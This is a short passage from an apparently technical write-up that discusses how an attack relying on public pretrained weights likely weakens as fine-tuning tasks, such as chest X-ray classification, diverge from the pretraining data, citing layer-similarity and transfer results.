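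*Tasks far from the pretraining data.* The 2023 attacks used only ordinary photographs of objects, animals and faces, though many experiments have measured how well features transfer to more distant tasks. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) found that fine-tuning moves the weights further when the pretraining data are unlike the new task. In Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray network, similarity to the public model fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 at the last main stage. Public weights would probably be a poor replacement for the later layers here, though they might still work for the first few. The LoRA paper suggests a more extreme hypothetical case: if the new task is in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could do better than a simple correction. But even features from distant tasks beat random ones in Yosinski and colleagues' tests, and the fine-tuned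 X-ray networks still had no barrier between them, so the attack is likely to weaken gradually as tasks get further from the pretraining data.
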